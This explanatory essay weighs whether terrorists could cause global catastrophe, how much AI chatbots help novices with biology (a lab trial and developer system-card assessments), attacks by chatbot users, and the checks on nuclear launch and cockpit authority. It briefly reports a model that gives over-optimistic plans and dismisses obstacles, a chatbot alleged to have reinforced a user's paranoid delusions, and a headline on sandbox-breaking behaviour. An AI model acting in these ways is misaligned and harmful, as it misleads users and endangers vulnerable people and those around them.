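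A motive that several people can share usually takes the form of an ideology. People join violent groups for many other reasons, such as family loyalty, romance or excitement, but few would accept the end of the world for any of them. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three ideologies that might suffice:

- **Cathartic utopianism** holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Aum believed this. Many groups with such beliefs simply wait for the end, and only those who think they must bring it about themselves are dangerous.
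- **Extreme environmentalism** holds that humanity, or at least civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if pressing a button would kill millions of people.
- **Strong negative utilitarianism** is also on Torres's list of possible motives. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted it.

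The goal also limits the choice of weapon. RISE wanted to repopulate the planet, so it had no use for a weapon that would make the Earth uninhabitable.

They then consider three routes to catastrophe. The first is a direct or provoked attack, such as an engineered pathogen or a deception that starts a nuclear war. This would require expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, or even one with a state sponsor. The second is sabotage of a measure that protects humanity, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Sabotage might take little skill, but it would cause a catastrophe only if the disaster was already on its way. The third is an unintended side effect. For example, a smaller biological attack might lead governments to ban research they later needed against a natural pandemic.

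Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that, in the near to medium term, terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival. They offer this as a preliminary judgement, without a numerical estimate, and warn that past failures may be a poor guide because a successful group might not resemble the ones that failed. Their conclusion does not cover most of the attacks that safeguards are meant to prevent. They say there is "little doubt" that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass casualties. An attack that killed 100,000 people would be compatible with their argument because it would not threaten humanity's survival.

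### Which steps AI weakens

Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument has a weakness that AI could make worse. It relies on lone individuals lacking the capacity for mass killing and on groups lacking a shared motive. An AI system that replaced several specialists would let an individual, or two close friends, attempt what used to require a larger group. The shortage of ideologies that can unite a group would then offer less protection, because a private delusion would be enough of a motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves list AI among the advances that may considerably lower the barriers.

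Smaller plots are also harder to detect. If each member of a conspiracy has a 20 per cent chance of informing on the others, the chance that nobody talks is about 17 per cent with eight members (0.8⁸) but 64 per cent with two. RISE failed because members informed on it. An AI company can partly make up for the lack of informants by reporting dangerous users, though OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

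It is less clear that AI would have solved Aum's problems. The group already had educated scientists, and much of its trouble came from its leader, Asahara, ignoring them. A chatbot could have offered the criticism his followers were afraid to give, but someone would have had to ask for it and then persuade him to listen. AI also does little to provide laboratories, materials or hands-on skill, although systems that control laboratory equipment could eventually do some of the manual work.

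Some people worry that chatbots might also affect the motive. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot had reinforced his belief that people were plotting against him. A chatbot could do the same for someone with a grievance against all of humanity. No known case of that kind has led to an attempt at mass killing with an unconventional weapon.

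### A trial with 153 novices

An experiment can test how much AI helps a beginner. Researchers use the term uplift for the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI system. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

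The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each four hours of training in using AI. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. They had no teacher or written instructions, but the laboratory and its supplies were ready for them.

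The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant.

This result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI increasing it 2.6 times. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

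Their other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

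A small gain at each stage could matter over a long project. If five independent stages each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 0.24 per cent of the time. Multiplying each chance by 1.4 raises that to 1.3 per cent, more than five times as much. The trial shows little sign of such compounding, since help improved results by an estimated factor of only 1.32 for all three core tasks together, perhaps because the same capable people tended to pass every task with or without it.

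Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone's hands may teach laboratory technique better than reading text, which fits Danzig's explanation of Aum's biological failures. But the five beginners who finished without AI got a long way in eight weeks using only the internet, although someone else had paid for their laboratory.

### What developers have found since

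AI companies test each new model for similar dangers before release. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

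In 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the second threshold, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports how outside experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

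The testers also found that the model gave optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while the others left them in their plans. A group like Aum, whose members had learned not to challenge anyone, would have particular trouble using such an adviser.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

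Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on two difficult scientific problems. Thirteen of 16 participants in one group and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without it. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

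Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. He doubts that the method would give warning if a later model overcame its weaknesses all at once. Any test that compares each model with the last may also fail to give warning, because in a long series of small increases, no single one may seem large enough to prompt action.

Most users don't have access to the model these experts tested. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while vetted organisations can apply for fuller access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The uplift available to an unvetted user therefore depends on how well those blocks work and how soon open-weight models become as capable.

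### Why the trial and the assessments can both be right

The novices in the trial used models from mid-2025, while Anthropic's assessments concern much stronger models from more than a year later. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

The tests also measured different things. The trial counted finished laboratory work by beginners, whereas Anthropic's experts mostly judged plans and advice. A good plan may be of little use to someone who cannot carry it out. Experts also know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, people who used AI more heavily were not detectably more successful at growing cells, which suggests that they needed more than access to AI.

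Opinions about AI's usefulness also warrant some caution. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. In Anthropic's exercise, the people who called their task impossible without the model had used it, but no matched team tried the task without it.

The standard of evidence also differs. A scientist running a trial reports an effect only when the data are hard to explain by chance, but a company may add safeguards on much weaker evidence. Anthropic says that it treats its models as having reached CB-1 "conservatively", without being sure that they have. The trial's combined estimate gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps with a typical task. A scientist can correctly call that inconclusive even though it gives a safety officer reason to block dangerous requests.

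Neither kind of test measures persistence under real conditions. Participants in the trial received pay, everything they needed for the work and tasks that were already separated, but about one in six still left early or missed too many sessions. Someone working in secret would have to find the money and materials, join the steps together and avoid arrest, but might also be far more determined than a student earning an hourly wage.

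### What attackers have used chatbots for

The attackers known to have used chatbots chose ordinary weapons. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, shot himself in a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He called the act a wake-up call for the country in his notes. He may have gained little from the chatbot because he already had military training.

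That April a gunman, whom police identified as a student at Florida State University, killed two people and wounded several others there. He had used ChatGPT before the attack and had reportedly asked it how the country would react to a shooting at the university. The following month in Finland, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at his school, all of whom survived. Investigators said he had used ChatGPT over several months of preparation. The Tumbler Ridge attack, in which the attacker used guns, is the deadliest case so far.

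In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Court records say that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He called himself a "pro-mortalist" and believed that nobody should be born, because life brings suffering. That belief is close to strong negative utilitarianism, the only motive on Kallenborn and Ackerman's list of ideologies for which they had found no attacker two years earlier. But he attacked a single building that stood for what he opposed, on a Saturday, when the clinic had no patients.

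These cases do not show that chatbots made any of the attacks possible. If 60 per cent of people in the attackers' age group use chatbots, about 60 per cent of attackers will have used one even if chatbots never help. Several of the people in these cases could have found the same information with a search engine.

The attackers' choice of weapons fits the objection Amodei takes most seriously, that disturbed people may not want to use a pathogen even if they can. Each attacker picked a place or group that meant something to them, and at least two seem to have cared about how the public would respond. A pathogen would not have suited any of these purposes well.

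But five cases are very few. Even if a quarter of all such attackers would have preferred a biological weapon, the chance of seeing none among five would be 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The attackers could get guns and explosives but not pathogens, so their choices are weak evidence of what they would have done if both had been equally easy to get. And some violent people do seek biological weapons. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made the toxin ricin for an Islamist attack.

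The requests that AI systems refuse would provide better evidence. If people who ask a chatbot for help with violence almost never ask about pathogens, even though asking takes little effort, then lack of motive is a real barrier, and people don't choose other weapons only because they are easier to use. AI companies already have records of these requests and could publish the totals without naming anyone or revealing what users asked.

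## Do checks work when the person being checked resists?

A US president already has the means to kill millions of people, and an airline pilot hundreds. If either comes to want those deaths, only the people nearby can prevent them. Those people may lack the authority, time or knowledge to step in, and the president or pilot may hide the problem, dismiss them or lock the door. Checks have failed in some aviation cases. No president is known to have given a deranged nuclear order, so the nuclear cases show only how officials prepared for one or what happened to an officer who raised the subject.

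### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major, was training to become a missile launch officer. Radiolab's documentary *Nukes* (2017) describes the checks he learned about. Two officers decoded each launch order separately, compared the results and had to turn their keys at the same moment. Both carried pistols in case one tried to force the other. Hering was satisfied with these precautions. But when the class discussed striking first, he noticed that nobody had explained what checks applied to the president, so he asked an instructor about them.

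Hering's instructor told him to put the question in writing. Hering wrote that he would turn his key, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to trust one man's health and personality blindly. The air force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation. Superiors told him that he should have more faith in the country's leaders and that he had no need to know. A military judge offered to tear up the question and forget the matter, but Hering still wanted an answer. When he asked for other duties, the air force withheld his promotion, stopped his flying, took away his security clearance and permanently disqualified him from its reliability programme. After he lost his appeals, the air force forced him to retire, and he became a lorry driver.

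General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command, later said that Hering had promised to turn his key only if he thought the order legal and morally necessary. Hering denied setting such conditions. If Dougherty was right, the air force had a serious reason to remove Hering. Sonya McMullen, a launch officer in the late 1990s, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if the other side doubts that the United States will respond. An officer in an underground bunker has almost no evidence about the president's state of mind, and might refuse a sane order because of something he read in a newspaper.

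But the air force could have answered Hering's question without letting him decide whether to launch. The answer was that no such check existed, which is still true. Knight-Boyle notes that the Defense Department reaffirmed the president's sole authority in 2024. Hering responded to the claim that he had no need to know by saying that he did, "because I am a human being" (Slate, *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age*, 2011).

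The air force designed its reliability programme to exclude officers with unsound judgement, but also used it to exclude an officer who had asked about the president's judgement. Other officers could learn from his case not to ask such questions. Excluding him probably did little direct harm to safety, however, because one crew's refusal would prevent only a small part of an attack. If a deranged order went to 100 crews and each had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, about 90 would still launch. If every order had to pass through one person, that person's refusal would stop all the launches.

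Nobody clearly holds that position. The historian Alex Wellerstein guesses that the defence secretary might be able to question an order, but that nobody more than a couple of steps below the president could. William Perry, who was defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, told Radiolab that he could only have given advice, and only if the president had called him.

### Schlesinger and Milley

By the summer of 1974, Watergate was destroying Richard Nixon's presidency and he was drinking heavily. Radiolab recounts that he told two congressmen he could pick up a telephone in the next room and in 20 minutes 60 million people would be dead. According to Slate, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly sent word down the chain of command that anyone who received "unusual orders" from Nixon should check with Schlesinger first. Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021)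 describes the request more narrowly, as covering nuclear launch orders. No written version is publicly known, so it is unclear exactly what Schlesinger said or how many officers heard it.

Nixon resigned that August without giving such an order, so the request was never tested. Blair thinks senior officials are poorly placed to improvise "extra-legal measures" against a misguided launch. An officer following the written procedure would have had no reason to call Schlesinger, and one who knew of the request would have had minutes to choose between a defence secretary's word and a valid code from the commander in chief.

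General Mark Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The chairman is the president's chief military adviser but commands no forces. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* that Milley believed Trump had gone into serious mental decline. According to a summary of their account in Freethought Blogs' *Checks on the president's ability to fire nuclear weapons* (2021), Milley gathered the officers who would handle a nuclear launch order and made them promise to involve him. He also called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him.

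Milley gave the Senate a milder version that September. He said Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had called him on 8 January, worried about nuclear weapons. He had told her that only the president could order a launch, but that the president did not launch alone. He then reviewed the procedures with his staff and informed the acting defence secretary. He said he knew he was outside the chain of command but part of the chain of communication, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He also said that civilian officials had known about his calls to China, and that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack.

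Milley says he reminded officers to hold the usual consultation. According to the book, he came close to making his own involvement a condition of launching. Trump gave no nuclear order, so neither account shows what the officers would have done.

An improvised check works only if the official hears of the order in time, recognises that it is deranged, is willing to object and persuades the officers to listen. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the check would stop one deranged order in 16. The promise that Milley reportedly obtained would have made it more likely that he heard of an order in time and that the officers listened to him, but an official still has to tell a deranged order from a merely reckless one within minutes.

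### Refusing an illegal order

In November 2017, after Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", the Senate Foreign Relations Committee examined the president's nuclear authority. No foreign affairs committee of either chamber had done so for 41 years. The published record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), includes testimony from General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013. He said that the armed forces do not blindly follow orders and that a nuclear order must be legal, which means it must serve a military need, distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. As commander, he shared responsibility for ensuring that nuclear orders met those tests.

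Unlike Schlesinger's request, this check has a basis in law. But the senators asked what would happen if a president insisted. Kehler said he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would come next, Kehler said he did not know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official who also testified, said the president could replace the commander or the defence secretary.

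A refusal might therefore only delay a launch. That could be enough if the president was drunk, but a persistent president needs just one willing replacement. If each commander had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, a president prepared to try five would find a willing one about two-thirds of the time. Kehler's test is also whether an order is legal, and a deranged order can be legal.

Even describing the right to refuse has become politically risky. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress told service members in a video that they can refuse illegal orders. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then moved to lower the retirement rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a former navy captain. Kelly sued in January 2026. The video was not about nuclear weapons, but a serving officer who saw how the Pentagon treated a senator might expect to be treated worse.

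### The objection from civilian control

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a US think tank, argues that the country's founders intended one commander to direct a war. It cites Alexander Hamilton, who wrote that directing a war calls for "the exercise of power by a single hand". On this view, a general who inserts himself into the launch process takes a veto that no voter or law gave him. He could use it against a sane president whose policy he disliked as well as against a deranged one. If he does so secretly, neither Congress nor the public can judge his reasons. This worry has some historical basis, since in the early 1950s several American generals favoured preventive nuclear war and the presidents refused.

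The objection is stronger against some of these men than others. Hering, by his own account, asked only whether a check existed. Schlesinger was a civilian appointed by Nixon, so his reported request undercut the president's authority but did not put a soldier above a civilian. An officer who refuses an illegal order is obeying the law made by Congress and the courts. Milley's actions, as the book describes them, are the hardest to defend, because they would mean that a serving general made even a lawful order depend on his involvement.

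Axios calls such steps "quasi-legal" and explains that officials resort to them because nobody has a clear way to make a system act almost instantly without giving one person sole authority. That may excuse an official in an emergency, but informal checks are poor lasting safeguards because a president who learns of one can appoint someone who will not use it. Successors can also see what happened to those who tried. In January 2025 Hegseth withdrew Milley's security clearance and bodyguards. A law requiring a second official's consent would answer much of the objection, because elected legislators would decide who held the veto and under what conditions.

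### The locked cockpit door

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required strong, locked cockpit doors. If the pilots pass out, crew members in the cabin can open the door with an emergency code. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so whoever is in the cockpit can block it. This protects the flight only if the dangerous person is in the cabin.

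Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot who crashed the Germanwings airliner in 2015, had suffered a depressive episode during his training in 2008. He recovered, and from 2009 he held a medical certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned. In practice, this relied on him to report a relapse. From December 2014 he saw several doctors about new symptoms. None of them, including one who recommended hospital treatment, told the airline or the aviation authorities. Some doctors wrote notes saying he was unfit for work, but he did not pass all of them on. Prosecutors later found torn-up notes at his home, including one that covered the day of the crash. The French investigators thought that fear of losing his licence and income had probably contributed to his silence.

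On 24 March 2015 Lubitz was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The captain left the cockpit for a few minutes, which European rules allowed even though it left one pilot alone. Lubitz put the aircraft into a descent. The captain asked him to open the door, knocked, and finally tried to break it down. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. The door held for about ten minutes, until the aircraft hit a mountainside and all 150 people on board died. According to prosecutors, Lubitz had searched online for cockpit door security in the days before the flight.

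His case shows that a safeguard against outsiders can help an insider cause harm. Without the lock, the captain and others might have reached him. A similar crash had already happened in November 2013, when a captain with the Mozambican airline LAM locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. Mozambican officials announced this within a month, but European regulators did not change the rule that let a pilot stay in the cockpit alone.

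A cockpit lock helps whoever is inside, sane or not. Such a lock kept Lubitz's captain out, but one also protected a JetBlue first officer in March 2012, when his captain became delusional on a flight from New York to Las Vegas. The first officer got him to leave the cockpit, locked the door and diverted to Texas. Passengers held the captain down in the cabin, and the aircraft landed safely.

The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they caused. The LAM and Germanwings crashes killed 183 people, and the attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000. If the locks had better than about a 1 in 16 chance of preventing another attack on that scale between 2001 and 2015, they saved more lives on average than were lost in the two crashes. This comparison leaves out Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 for reasons nobody has established. It also assumes that an open door would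 have saved everyone on the two flights, which may overstate the harm the locks did.

Regulators therefore kept the cockpit doors but tried to ensure that nobody was alone behind them. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant would step in when one pilot went to the toilet. Many airlines adopted the rule within days, and US airlines already followed it.

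In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice that two people always be in the cockpit, letting each airline decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the two-person rule the following year. It had concluded that the rule did not make flights safer, partly because swapping a pilot for a flight attendant kept the door open longer and could give a hijacker an opportunity. The rule also let many more people into the cockpit, any of whom might be dangerous.

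A flight attendant usually cannot fly the aircraft, but can open the door and let the other pilot back in. A second person may also discourage someone who needs to be alone, as Lubitz apparently did. Neither effect is certain. In 1982, two colleagues in the cockpit struggled with Seiji Katagiri for control, but the aircraft still crashed. Of the 174 people on board, 150 survived.

Crashes of this kind are too rare for the airlines' experience to show whether the rule works. If one happened every ten years on average, the chance of none during two years of the rule would be about 82 per cent even if the rule did nothing.

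Europe has since tried to deal with pilots' reasons for staying silent. Since 2021, EU airlines have had to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them, and to give pilots access to a support programme where they can discuss problems with trained colleagues. A depressed pilot may use such a programme if he trusts that asking for help will not end his career, but a pilot who believes his colleagues are his enemies probably won't use it.

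Like the cockpit lock, the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a safeguard, which Truman claimed against his own generals. Unlike Lubitz, a president needs other people to carry out the order, but those people have trained to act within minutes.

### The threats against Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Congress had not authorised the war. CBS News' *Senate votes down effort to restrict Trump's Iran war powers* reports that the administration and most Republicans in Congress considered the strikes within the president's legal authority. Trump told Congress in a letter that the threat from Iran had become "untenable". In March the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to end the fighting.

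On 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". He was demanding that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz and agree to a deal, and he threatened its power plants, bridges, oil wells and desalination plants, according to The Whistler's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Strike On Iran Despite Previous Threats*. Conventional bombs can destroy all of these, but the scale of the threat made many people think of nuclear weapons. *Democrats begin to realize that an illegal war* (Groves, Mascaro and Freking, 2026) reports that dozens of Democrats called for his removal through impeachment or the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. So did some prominent figures on the right, including former Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene.

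Trump then agreed to a two-week ceasefire. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said his "very, very strong threat" had made Iran ask for the ceasefire and agree to reopen the strait. By her account, he was bargaining deliberately, much as Nixon had hoped to do by seeming mad. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said a commander in chief who was truly in control would never have got into such a mess. The ceasefire doesn't show which of them was right, because a calculated threat and an impulsive one could have had the same result.

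The calls to remove the president failed. Groves and colleagues judged that any attempt would fail as long as Republicans controlled Congress. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment would have required the vice president and the cabinet to act against the president who had chosen them. This is evidence that a president's allies are unlikely to remove him over a threat, but not that they would do nothing if he ordered a nuclear strike.

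Trump ruled out nuclear use several times. Later in April he told reporters, "No, I wouldn't use it." In August he called the idea "a stupid question" because, in his view, he had already defeated Iran (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*). On 15 October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Political Wire, *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran*, 2026). Benari's *Trump rules out nuclear strike on Iran* (2026) connects that statement with reports that he was considering the MOAB, a very large conventional bomb.

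More than 200 campaign groups were not reassured. Their appeal to Congress, reported in Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, lists threats Trump made between April and September. In June he spoke of an "ultimate alternative, hopefully never to be used again", and in September he asked when he should "blow the entire nation up". The groups contrasted these remarks with a "single statement" ruling out nuclear weapons, although he had made at least three. They are still right to worry about relying on his word, since he could change his mind and would need nobody's consent to use nuclear weapons.

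In June both chambers of Congress passed a resolution telling Trump to stop the hostilities with Iran, but it did not end the war. Townhall's *President Trump Torches Republican 'Losers' After Senate Advances War Powers Resolution* (2026) gives the Senate vote as 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favour, and quotes Trump calling the resolution "poorly timed and meaningless". He argued that it weakened his position in negotiations with Iran. The Indian Express' *Trump wins as US Senate rejects fresh Iran war powers resolution* (2026) reports that the measure did not have the force of law. If it had been binding and Trump had vetoed it, an override would have needed 66 of the 98 senators who voted, 16 more than supported it.

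The next day, after Trump had met privately with Republican senators, a similar resolution failed by 47 votes to 50. Senator Rand Paul, who had supported the first, voted "present", saying he wanted to give Trump room to negotiate a lasting peace. Fighting escalated again in July. In September the Senate rejected another resolution by 50 votes to 49, as The National's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026) reports. In November it rejected one that the House had passed, by 51 votes to 48, according to Republic World's *US Senate Republicans Block Iran War Powers Resolution*.

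All these votes concerned conventional war, which Congress and other officials can influence more than a nuclear launch. By law, orders for conventional operations normally pass from the president through the defence secretary to the commanders. A long war also needs continued supplies of money and weapons, which Congress can refuse to provide. A nuclear strike would use weapons the country has already paid for, and it could be over before Congress met. If Congress has not been able to end a conventional war in nine months, similar votes would certainly not stop a launch that takes minutes. But votes on conventional war do not show how senators would react to a nuclear strike.

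The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, points out that they will still be far short of the votes to override a veto. He expects them to need bills that Trump is reluctant to veto, and probably some Republican support. Lawyers for Iranian civilians who lost relatives have gone to court instead, asking a federal judge on 4 December to rule that Trump had violated the Constitution by starting the war, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*.

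Government funding runs out on 11 December, which gives opponents of the war some leverage. Common Dreams' *Warren Says 'Not One More Penny' for Trump's Illegal Iran War* describes an amendment from four Democratic senators that would bar the Pentagon from paying for military operations against Iran without authorisation from Congress, except to defend against an Iranian attack. The amendment is aimed at the conventional war, but its wording seems broad enough to also cover a nuclear first strike on Iran. It would give a commander in Kehler's position a much clearer legal reason to refuse a launch order, though it could not physically block one.
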